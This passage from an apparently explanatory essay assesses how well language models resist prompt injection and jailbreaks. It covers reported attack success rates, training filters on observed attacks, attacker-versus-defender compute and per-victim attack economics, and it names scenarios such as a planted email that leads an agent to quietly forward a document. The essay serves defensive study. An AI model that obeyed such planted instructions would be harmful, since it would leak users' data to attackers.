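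Later results are even better, though hard to compare. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so safeguards outside the model may have contributed.

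Some new models have resisted attacks less well than earlier ones. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's score for resistance to known injections fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic reported that one new model did worse than Opus 4.7 on attacks in coding tasks. VentureBeat found no such figure in the safety documents for Google's and Meta's models.

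These numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies, because OpenAI's score covers known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic's tests use attackers that adapt. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.2 didn't show how the attack success rate changed with repeated attempts. A developer can test its own model with access that outsiders lack, and can usefully run the same attacker against every new version. But outsiders can't repeat the test, and the developer decides which attacks, budgets and settings to publish.

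### Training on attacks seen in use

Peng and colleagues' method trains an input filter on imitations of an observed jailbreak. The defender has to do very little searching for attacks because the attackers have already done it. The method only modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

OpenAI describes a similar use of its Atlas loop. When the company sees outsiders using a new technique, it can reproduce the technique internally, train on it, and update the product. The defender responds only after the technique has been used, but an attacker who keeps using a successful attack risks revealing the method.

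The approach depends on detecting attacks quickly, which Peng and colleagues list among the problems that need more research. The theoretical limit on successful attacks by a changing attacker also assumes that the defender sees every success. A jailbreak sent to a public chatbot leaves a record in the company's logs, but a planted email that makes an agent quietly forward a document may leave nothing that looks unusual, and the document has already been forwarded by the time anyone reports the attack.

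### The attacker's costs and the defender's

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that the attack success rate could change drastically with more computation for the attacker, more computation for the defender or a larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite this line of work and write that larger models aren't consistently more robust, but that more attack computation predictably raises the success rate. In their own tests of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the benefit of size also varied with the type of attack.

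The Go results come closest to a measured comparison of the computation used by attackers and defenders. New attackers needed between 5% and 26% of the computation used to train the program they beat. These percentages make attacking look slightly easier relative to defending than it was, because most of the program's training went into learning to play Go well. But the defender also had to run the attack search in every round, which took far more computation than the rest of retraining.

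A large developer of language models has some advantages that the Go defenders lacked. It can read the victim model's hidden reasoning, train an attacker on more hardware than most criminals could rent, and spread the cost over all its users. An outside attacker has to send queries to a service that may detect them. SecPO, with far fewer resources than a large developer, raised the mean cost of a successful attack about fortyfold.

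Whether a higher search cost deters anyone depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. If a search costs $C$ and produces an injection that works on a share $p$ of $m$ targets, the search cost per victim is

$$\frac{C}{p\,m}$$

If $C$ is $10 and $p$ is 95%, an attack on one chosen person costs $10.53, while the same injection emailed to 1,000 people costs about one cent per victim. A fortyfold increase in $C$ would raise these figures to $421 and 42 cents. The first might discourage a petty thief, but the second would still be cheap for anyone stealing passwords. Lowering $p$ helps in both cases, and so does forcing the attacker to search separately for each target. The Gemini tests are valuable because they measure injections that work across many users.

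The view that retraining merely moves the weakness best fits the Go results and Gemini's calendar tool, where a familiar kind of attacker found a new version of its attack with moderate effort. It fits GPT-Red and SecPO less well. GPT-Red improved resistance to held-out attacks as well as familiar ones, and attackers had to work much harder against SecPO for fewer successes. Both later projects trained on attacks found by much stronger searches than the fixed templates used for Meta-SecAlign, which probably explains part of the difference. The evidence that retraining makes attacks harder is therefore stronger for recent models than it was in 2024, but much of it comes from developers testing their own models.

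Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, reached a similar view in June when commenting on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He thought that training was making attacks much harder, but he still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. Even if the 6,000 attempts were independent, they would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 0.05% for attacks from the same source. To learn about an attacker with a better method, a developer would have to retrain a strong attacker against the finished model, let it search for a stated number of queries, and publish how much effort success took.
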